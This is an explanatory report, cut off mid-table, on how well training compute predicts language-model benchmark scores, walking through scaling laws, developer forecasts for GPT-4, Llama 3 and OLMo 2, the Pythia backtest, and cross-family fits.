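# Does training compute predict AI capabilities less well for the largest models?

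## What does it mean to predict a model's capabilities from its training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication, and usually write the total as a power of ten. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The institute also estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a year since 2020.

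Models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so they can use that figure to make a rough early estimate of how capable the model will be. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capabilities, and the EU AI Act relies on the same idea when it uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

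"Capabilities" here nearly always means scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with checkable answers. A common example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single weighted average of benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores across 77 openly available models. It therefore makes some sense to call one model generally more capable than another, though the average leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

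### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual accounting. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Training then runs a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six:

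training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published all the inputs needed to check the formula against Llama 3. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's older GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. The largest Llama 3 model therefore took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3, or a little over two orders of magnitude more.

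The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the formula counts only those. The formula also covers only pretraining, the first and historically largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which is all the training that comes afterwards.

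Many developers don't publish a model's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on. Outsiders can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, applies this method to the image model ImageGPT. It multiplies 2,500 chip-days by 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second and an assumed 30% utilization to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% utilization, so this assumption can change the estimate by a factor of up to 1.7.

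The uncertainty in compute estimates can still be large. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 either way. GPT-4 is in the least certain grade because its figure rests on secondhand reporting. For some models, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores. It warns users to exclude those entries from any study of how compute relates to scores, since the estimates already assume such a relation.

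### From compute to prediction error on text

The loss is an intermediate quantity between training compute and a benchmark score. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.0 (in natural-log units) corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 14%.

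Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in training compute. When developers choose the model size well and have enough data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Tenfold compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78 with ten times the compute and to 1.59 with a hundred times, and the typical probability the model assigns to the right token would rise from 14% to 17% to 20%. These gains are small, but Kaplan and colleagues saw the pattern hold over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

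It cannot hold forever, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable for any reader. Later formulas therefore add a floor. The version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, is

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute, and A and α are positive numbers that the researcher fits to data. Such a formula is called a scaling law. The name oversells it a little. As *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions, physical laws have centuries of precise experiments behind them, while the exponents of scaling laws need not be universal.

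Scaling laws have already needed one serious revision. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They split the loss above its lowest achievable level into two terms, one that shrinks as parameters grow and another that shrinks as tokens grow. So two runs with identical compute can end at different losses if one has the wrong balance of parameters and tokens.

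### From prediction error to a benchmark score

The second link, from loss to accuracy, follows an S-curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a weak model has a high loss and guesses at random, while a strong model has a low loss and its accuracy levels off at 100%. The paper measures loss on the benchmark's own answers, which tracks accuracy more closely than loss on general text does for most of its tasks. Meta's team used the same two steps to forecast Llama 3's scores before training it.

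Many researchers skip the middle quantity and draw the S-curve straight against compute. The standard form is the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

The score runs from 0 to 1. The steepness b is how much each tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong). Changing a shifts the curve left or right. On its own, a has no useful meaning because it describes a model trained with a single operation, but −a/b is the base-10 logarithm of the compute at which the score reaches 50%.

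If b = 1.5 and a = −37.5, the midpoint lies at 10²⁵ FLOP. The curve then predicts scores of 5% at 10²³ FLOP, 18% at 10²⁴, 50% at 10²⁵, 82% at 10²⁶ and 95% at 10²⁷. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 32 points on either side of the midpoint, but only 13 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Errors in compute also change the predicted score most near the midpoint. If the compute of the model at 50% is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, its predicted score could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

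Better training methods raise a. If a new method raises a by 1.5, every model trained with it scores as if it had been trained with ten times the compute.

Predicting scores from log compute with a logistic curve, without modelling the loss, assumes that the loss falls in a straight line as log compute rises. A power law with a small exponent is almost straight over two or three orders of magnitude, but over ten it visibly curves, because each further order of magnitude cuts the loss by less than the one before. All else equal, a logistic curve fitted on small models would therefore overpredict the scores of very large ones. The curve's floor and ceiling also have to suit the benchmark. A four-option exam has a floor of about 25%, and a benchmark may have a ceiling other than 1. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) sets the ceiling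 at 1.67 for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks on which scores can go above 1. That figure is the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's creators judged achievable on its tasks.

### Two people who make the prediction

The formula looks the same whoever uses it, but a developer and an outside observer are doing quite different things with it.

A developer can forecast a large model's scores from smaller models trained with the same recipe. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix as the two larger models whose scores they wanted to forecast, using in total less than 1% of the larger models' compute. When only size and training length change, a and b have a fair chance of staying constant. However, the forecast applies only to that recipe, and Ruan and colleagues point out that such fits often rely on just three to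 five models.

An outside observer has no such control, and draws one curve through published models from many developers, using whatever compute figures exist. Ruan and colleagues write the logistic relation with a separate a and b for every model family (a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes), because the families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. Within each family, a weighted average of scores rose in a nearly straight line with log compute. Epoch AI similarly holds that compute predicts scores within a family, and that the two are still correlated across families but the prediction is less precise.

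Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. Any curve that predicts MMLU scores from compute alone would give both models nearly the same score, so it must be wrong about at least one of them by about 3.5 points or more.

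### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

A curve that passes close to the points used to fit it may still predict other models poorly, so it has to be tested on models left out of the fit. Predicting the capabilities of a model whose compute falls inside the range of the fit is interpolation, and predicting those of a model beyond that range is extrapolation. In a backtest, the researcher fits the method on earlier or smaller models only, predicts the capabilities of the held-out models, and compares the predictions with the actual results.

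Take an invented case. Two models, with 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, score 20% and 35%. Two points fix the two letters exactly, at b = 0.77 and a = −19.0, and the curve then makes these predictions for three models held out of the fit:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of prediction | Predicted | Observed | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23.5 | interpolation | 27% | 29% | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | extrapolation by one order of magnitude | 54% | 50% | 4 |
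| 10²⁶ | extrapolation by two orders of magnitude | 71% | 81% | 10 |

The usual summary of prediction errors is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. For errors of 2, 4 and 10 points, the average squared error is (4 + 16 + 100) / 3 = 40, so the RMSE is 6.3 points. This is higher than the plain average of 5.3 points because squaring gives the large miss more weight.

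Published backtests differ in which models they hold out. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) sorted models from one family by training compute and fitted the smaller training runs to predict the largest. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models from many developers by release date and divided them into four groups, fitting the first to predict the second, then the first two to predict the third, and so on. When they predicted scores directly from log compute, the RMSE for leading models was 0.119, about 12 points. Later models are usually larger and also use newer methods, so a single error figure from this second design doesn't show which of the two made prediction harder.

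### Which models are at the frontier

"Frontier" has at least two meanings in this literature. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its model database counts a model as frontier if it was among the top 10 by training compute when it came out, while an Epoch AI study of how long training runs last used the top five. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as frontier if no model with less compute scored higher, so even a small model can qualify.

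The model trained with the most compute is often not the one that scores highest. In early 2022 the largest dense language model by compute was Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, using an estimated 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla, at about 5.9 × 10²³, beat it across a wide range of tests. In this report, "frontier model" means one of the models with the most training compute at its release, and "state-of-the-art model" means the highest scorer. The distinction matters when backtesting a curve that predicts scores from compute. Checking the curve only against record-setting models selects those that did unusually well for their compute, so the curve will seem to predict too low even if it is right on average.

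In the invented table, the largest model had the largest error, but it was also furthest from the data, so its size may not be the reason. A mid-sized model predicted from models a hundred times smaller might have had just as large an error. A fair comparison would predict each model from others the same number of orders of magnitude below it, with as many data points, equally reliable compute figures, and a benchmark with as much room left to improve. The question is whether, under those conditions, errors are larger at the top of the compute range than in the middle. There are four reasons to suspect so: very few models are at the top, the best models have saturated many benchmarks (they score so high that the test no longer separates them), better algorithms keep shifting the curve, and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct answers, can raise scores with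 little extra compute.

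## How well can a developer predict its next large model from its own smaller ones?

A developer that forecasts from its own smaller models can keep the training recipe fixed. If forecasts from compute fail even then, they are unlikely to do better across developers whose recipes differ. In the published tests, forecasts are fairly good when the largest of the smaller models is within a factor of about 100 of the target. Beyond that, the evidence is mixed, and the most impressive results come from developers who chose which of their own forecasts to publish.

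### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of GPT-4's loss and programming ability. To forecast the loss, the team trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their results. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using partial results from it, the team predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction, but OpenAI did not disclose the size of the error or how much compute GPT-4 took.

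The programming forecast used HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

average of −log(pass rate) = A × C^(−α)

Suppose a small model's average is 2.0, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of e⁻², or 14%. If α is 0.2, using a thousand times as much compute multiplies the average by 1000^(−0.2) ≈ 0.25. The average falls to 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises to about 60%.

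The team registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one OpenAI plots, and almost as accurate for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI doesn't explain this shortfall. It may come from the formula, which predicts that pass rates climb all the way to 100%, because a few ambiguous problems would be enough to prevent that.

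The team fit its forecast only to problems that every small model had solved at least once, because a pass rate very close to zero is almost impossible to measure. The forecast therefore doesn't cover problems the small models never solved, which are often the ones people most want to know about in a new model.

OpenAI also names a task it could not predict this way. Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones scored worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating a smooth curve from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

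*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta forecast its 405-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the ARC Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and fitted a straight line from compute to the loss on correct answers. It then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, adding the older and larger Llama 2 models even though they had different training data. The forecast was only slightly too low. The paper describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, though going from 10²² FLOP to the large model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ is closer to 3.6.

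This is the only forecast in this group for a model whose developer has confirmed using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, so it deserves some weight. But it covers only one benchmark, the ARC Challenge, on which GPT-4 had scored 96.3% the year before. A model with as much compute as the largest Llama 3 probably sits near the flat top of the S-curve, where errors in the predicted loss have little effect on the predicted score.

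Using the same training recipe at every size doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because a step in it can help small models more than large ones. The same paper describes Meta's tests of annealing, a last phase of training in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls to zero. Annealing on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. A forecast based on small models that had been through this step would have overestimated the large model's gains.

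### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues published a much more complete account, with predicted and actual scores for eight benchmarks. They predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens (1.6 × 10²³ FLOP) and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens (3.9 × 10²³ FLOP). They extrapolated from a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Twenty is roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

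The method then has two steps, which the researchers fitted separately for each benchmark.

1. They predict the *task loss* from model size and data. This is the loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question. The formula is task loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The 16 finished ladder models provide the data for its five unknowns.
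2. They predict accuracy from the task loss with an S-curve. Here they could also use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so they had about 1,400 data points. They also added an artificial point at which a loss of zero gives 100% accuracy, because on some benchmarks the small models were too weak to show where the curve goes.

To forecast a large model, they put its N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

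| Benchmark | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

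The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. Predictions were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks but off by 6.9 points on average on the other four. The largest errors, 10.4 and 11.1 points, were on the ARC Challenge, which Meta had forecast well. The loss predicted from the ladder was too high, and the S-curve gave too low an accuracy for that loss, so both errors lowered the predicted accuracy. Unlike Meta, the researchers had no larger models to help fit the upper part of the S-curve, and the 7B and 13B models were still on its steep part.

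The first formula's errors on the two targets were hard to predict from its close fit to the ladder models. It matched the ladder models' losses to within 1.2% on every benchmark, but its average error on the targets was 5.2% and 6.6%, and its error on ARC-Easy was 13.3% and 16.0%.

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a sign that could warn a developer of prediction errors. They measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model, and found that it correlated strongly (0.82) with the error of the second step on the 7B model. I would not rely on this correlation for forecasting. It covers ten benchmarks, including two that the researchers had dropped from the main test because scores on them didn't rise steadily with scale. One of the two, WinoGrande, had by far the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the figures in the same table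 give a correlation of only about 0.33.

The low error on MMLU also partly reflects how the method was chosen. The researchers tested several versions on the two target models and kept the one that did best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. When they used the loss on general web text as the intermediate quantity, the relative error on the ARC Challenge fell from 16.9% to 1.4% for the 7B model, while the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 2.2%. A single formula with no intermediate loss had an error of 5.6% on MMLU. A developer who hasn't yet trained the large model can't know which version to pick, so its real uncertainty is closer to the spread between them.

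The question format also helped. The researchers scored each model by comparing its loss on the full text of each answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, which Bhagia and colleagues say models can't do until they have several billion parameters. All sixteen models in the ladder are smaller than that, so in the letter format they would have guessed at random, leaving nothing to extrapolate.

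### A cheaper ladder, and compute on its own

A developer wants to use as little compute as possible on the forecast. The full ladder used 3.2% of the 7B model's compute. When Bhagia and colleagues removed the larger ladder models to cut this to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%, or roughly 6 percentage points. Judging by the sizes of the ladder models, 0.1% covers only about six of them, the largest about 3.5 orders of magnitude below the target, and six data points are barely enough to fit five unknowns. The errors on the two ARC benchmarks fell slightly with the smaller ladder, probably by luck. For a developer with a fixed amount of compute, the researchers recommend adding larger models rather than training the small ones for longer.

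They also tried using compute alone in the first step, instead of size and data. The error in the predicted MMLU loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% for the 7B model and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the 13B model, though predictions for the two ARC benchmarks improved. Compute alone doesn't indicate how a developer divided it between model size and data, and the 7B target was trained on about 28 times the recommended number of tokens.

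Schaeffer and colleagues worked out how much an unbalanced budget costs. They proved that a compute-only law is what the size-and-data law becomes when the developer splits every budget optimally. Any other split multiplies the part of the error that compute can reduce by

(γ / (β + γ)) × r^(−β) + (β / (β + γ)) × r^γ

where r is the number of parameters divided by the optimal number, and β and γ are the exponents for parameters and tokens. Take both exponents as 0.3. A run with twice the optimal number of parameters, and so half the optimal tokens, performs like a balanced run with about 87% of its compute. At ten times the optimal number it performs like a run with only 23%. So even one developer's models follow a single compute curve only if it balances all of them in a similar way.

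### The backtest on the Pythia models

The studies above tested one or two forecasts each. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how the error depends on the distance to the target by repeating the forecast with fits that stopped at different points below it. They used Pythia, a family of openly released models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. They chose it because it was the only public family they knew of with many saved checkpoints, known token counts and a wide enough range of compute, about five orders of magnitude.

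They used 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH, all randomly chosen. Each checkpoint attempted each problem at least 16,384 times. Small models rarely succeed, so with fewer attempts many of their measured pass rates would have been zero. The GSM8K attempts alone took more than 81,000 GPU hours.

The score was pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model made n attempts at a problem and s succeeded, then

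pass-at-k = 1 − choose(n − s, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. So pass-at-3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all 128 problems. The researchers then fitted OpenAI's formula with a floor added, separately for each value of k:

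−log(pass-at-k) = E + A × C^(−α)

The target was the 12B model after 300 billion tokens of training, at about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. The researchers fitted the formula only to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted the target and recorded the error, then repeated this with higher limits.

On GSM8K, the forecasts for k = 1 and k = 100 became reliable only once the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target, and the forecast for k = 10,000 only within about 1.5. The fitted values of E, A and α were also unstable until the fit came within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, when they settled at the values that the full data gave. In their discussion of earlier work, Schaeffer and colleagues call the compute-only law brittle and put its reliable range at one to two orders of magnitude.

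"Reliable" here means a relative error of about 10% in −log(pass-at-k) for the smaller values of k. If the true pass rate is 5%, an error of up to 10% either way puts the forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. For k = 10,000, the relative error settled at a much higher level, somewhere below 100%. But with that many attempts the models solve nearly every GSM8K problem, so −log(pass-at-k) is close to zero, and a very large relative error can be a small error in percentage points.

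On MATH, the exponent α stayed stable even when the fit stopped three orders of magnitude below the target, a longer range than on GSM8K. The researchers say they don't know why. The limit of two orders of magnitude has therefore been shown only for one model family on one benchmark.

They also fitted a law that takes parameters and tokens separately, as the model ladder does. It fit the checkpoints more closely overall than the compute-only law, but its errors were comparatively large on the checkpoints with the most compute, and the researchers warn that it "may struggle with extrapolation to the frontier." In the backtest it did no better overall at predicting the 12B model. A fit across the whole range can look excellent despite a few misses at the highest compute, because most of the checkpoints are small and used little compute, so those misses barely affect the average.

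A third law predicts the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution. Its parameters were far more stable, and settled even when the fit stopped about five orders of magnitude below the target. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer can measure that probability only after training the model. To use the law in advance, the developer would first have to predict the probability from compute.

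### Why small runs do not fix the curve

The floor E and the exponent α describe how the curve bends. Over a short range of low compute it hardly bends, so very different pairs of values fit almost equally well. For example, two invented curves agree exactly at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, but one has no floor and α = 0.10, while the other has a floor of 2 and α = 0.16.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Pass rate with no floor | Pass rate with a floor of 2 |
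|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10^18.5 | 0.48% | 0.49% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| 10²⁰ | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 10²¹ | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 10²² | 9.2% | 5.4% |

If the data stop at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a researcher has to choose between the curves based on a difference of about 0.01 points, which ordinary scatter between checkpoints can hide. One more checkpoint at slightly higher compute can change which curve fits best, though data at 10²¹ FLOP would make the choice easy. At 10²² FLOP, three orders of magnitude above where the data stop, the forecasts differ by a factor of 1.7.

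The scatter is probably also worst at the small end. Small models fail some problems in all of their thousands of attempts, so their measured pass rates come out too low. Some of their successes may be lucky guesses at a number, which need not follow the same law as solving the problem, though the study doesn't test this. The researchers also used checkpoints from the middle of long runs in place of finished small models. A developer training a series of small models to make predictions would lower the learning rate at the end of each run, as Bhagia and colleagues did, because this has a large effect on performance. The Pythia test may therefore be somewhat harder than the prediction task a careful developer faces.

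Even a stable floor isn't necessarily a general limit on what more compute can achieve. The full fit for single attempts at GSM8K has a floor of about 2, which in natural logarithms means that the pass rate could never exceed 14%, however much compute the developer used. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark. The comparison isn't a fair test of the law, because GPT-4 had a different recipe, a different prompt and some GSM8K training problems in its training data, but it does show that the floor is specific to the Pythia recipe.

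### Distance to the target, and distance to the frontier

| Forecast | Compute of the target (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above the largest model in the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | undisclosed | about 4 | accurate, no figure given |
| GPT-4, part of HumanEval | undisclosed | about 3 | accurate except on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3 405B, ARC Challenge | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 (for the loss) | slightly too low |
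| OLMo 2 13B, eight benchmarks | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.3 | average error 4.2 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, eight benchmarks | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.9 | average error 3.8 points |
| Pythia 12B, GSM8K | 2.16 × 10²² | varied | reliable within about 1.5 to 2 |

The longest extrapolations in the table have the best reported results, contrary to what the Pythia backtest suggests. I think selection explains much of this. OpenAI designed its training methods to scale predictably, dropped the hardest problems, and grouped the rest by difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such grouping may improve predictions, but leave testing this to later work. Loss is also easier to predict than a benchmark score. The tests that report every error, on benchmarks chosen before the forecast, have errors of several points when extrapolating across around two orders of magnitude.

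These tests give little evidence on whether prediction gets worse for the largest models. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the target fixed and moved the fit closer to it, so they measured the effect of distance rather than size. The two OLMo 2 models come closest to a comparison of sizes. The larger one had the larger error on six of the eight benchmarks, but it was also further from the ladder.

All the tests with full error figures also used models well below the frontier. The Pythia target used about 1/460 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 13B OLMo 2 model used less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. If the Pythia distance between ladder model and target did carry over to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would need a ladder model trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the upper end of that range is above the EU threshold. A developer could afford one such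 model, which would use only 1 to 3% of the final run's compute, but nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

The forecasts also cover models only up to the end of pretraining, or even earlier. Bhagia and colleagues predicted how the OLMo 2 models would perform before their final annealing stage. This limit mattered less for GPT-4, whose exam results OpenAI attributed mainly to pretraining, than it does for models later trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A developer can't predict those gains from its smaller pretrained models unless it gives each of them the same later training.

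## How well do fits across many developers' models predict newer ones?

Outside observers can only study the models developers have released, each trained with a different recipe. When researchers fit one curve to these models and use it to predict the scores of newer or larger models from compute alone, the typical error is about 12 points in one backtest and over 30 points on some tasks. Predictions based on a model's other benchmark scores are much more accurate, but nobody can make them until the model exists. Nearly all the models in these tests were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the results describe mid-sized models much better than the largest ones.

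### Does one gain predict the next?

The 2022 forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tests whether tasks that improve a lot between a small model and a medium one also improve a lot between the medium one and a large one, as they should if some tasks benefit from scale more than others. Using published scores for three DeepMind and Google model families (Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM), the post plots each task's gain at one step up in size against its gain at the next.

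The author concluded that recent improvement on a task does not predict the next improvement on it. Comparing PaLM's gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters with its gains from 62 to 540 billion gave an R² of 0.04, so the first gain accounted for only 4% of the variation in the second. Gopher's gains up to 7 billion parameters also did not predict its gains from 7 to 280 billion.

One reply blamed the method. Individual tasks often have only about 100 questions, so if a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Two training runs of the same model would also score a little differently. Raw percentages also compress differences near 0% and 100%, where scores on many tasks usually fall.

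The squashing can strongly affect the correlation between successive gains. On the S-curve with b = 1.5 from the first section, successive tenfold increases in compute add 13, 32, 32 and 13 points. Suppose three tasks follow that curve exactly but start at different points on it. With two tenfold increases in compute, the first task gains 13 and then 32 points, the second gains 32 and 32, and the third gains 32 and 13. The correlation between first and second gains is −0.5, even though anyone who knows the curve can predict every gain.

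The author reran the Gopher comparison in log-odds, which removes the squashing, and the correlation was still zero. They also argued that noise couldn't be the explanation, because noise should make the correlation negative. The medium model's score enters both gains, with a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second, so a lucky score for the medium model makes the first gain look larger and the second look smaller. If each task has the same true gain at both steps, the expected correlation is

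correlation = (T − N) / (T + 2N)

where T is the variance of the true gains across tasks and N is the variance of the noise in a single score. Pure noise gives −0.5. The result is zero when T equals N, for example when true gains typically differ by 5 points between tasks and each score has 5 points of noise.

The two effects don't need to cancel exactly for the correlation to look like zero, though the post's author thought it unlikely that they would cancel every time. With about 60 tasks, any correlation between roughly −0.25 and 0.25 is hard to tell from zero, and the formula gives a value in that range whenever T is between 0.4 and 2 times N. The post is therefore good evidence against forecasting performance on a single task from its last gain, but weak evidence against fitting a curve through many models, which it didn't try. David Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model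 benchmark performance?* did fit such curves. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, it found that training compute predicts aggregated performance on a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual ones.

### Families with the same compute and different scores

Combining benchmark scores can also help an observer compare developers. Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it works as a measure of general capability, and it covers nearly 80% of the variation. The next two mostly separate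 mathematics and programming from the other benchmarks, and they bring the total to about 97%.

Their data also show why they didn't use compute as the common scale. These are some of the models, with their MMLU scores:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 5.1 × 10²³ | 55.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.9% |
| Yi 34B | 6.1 × 10²³ | 76.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.5% |
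| Qwen1.5 32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 74.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69.8% |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 69.6% |

The first six models differ in training compute by at most a factor of 1.7, so any smooth curve would predict similar scores for them. Their actual scores span 21 points, or about 12 without CodeLlama, which Meta specialised for code. Falcon 180B was trained with six times as much compute as Yi 34B but scored 7 points lower.

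Ruan and colleagues fit a separate line for each model family, predicting the first component from log compute. The lines fit closely in all 12 families they plot (R² between 0.94 and 1.00), but their slopes differ a lot. Ten times the compute raised the component by 0.52 in Llama 2, 0.43 in Qwen1.5, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. Some of that difference may come from model size rather than training recipe. The OPT and Pythia models are smaller, and all of them score close to chance on MMLU, so any gains from extra compute would barely show on that benchmark.

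With a line for each family, a researcher can express any model's capability as the compute one reference family would need to match it. The Llama 2 line is 0.52x − 0.92 and the Qwen1.5 line is 0.43x − 0.52, where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has x = 3 and a component value of 0.77. A Llama 2 model would need x = (0.77 + 0.92) / 0.52 = 3.25 to match it, which is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For actual predictions, the researchers use a weighted sum of all three components, with weights they fit to each task.

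### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the other 30, the largest of which used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The tasks included four that earlier work had called "emergent" because small models fail at them and large ones suddenly succeed. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many models below the original cutoff had already mastered the task. The table shows their errors as RMSE in percentage points, converted from mean squared errors.

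| Task | From log compute | From the first component | From three components |
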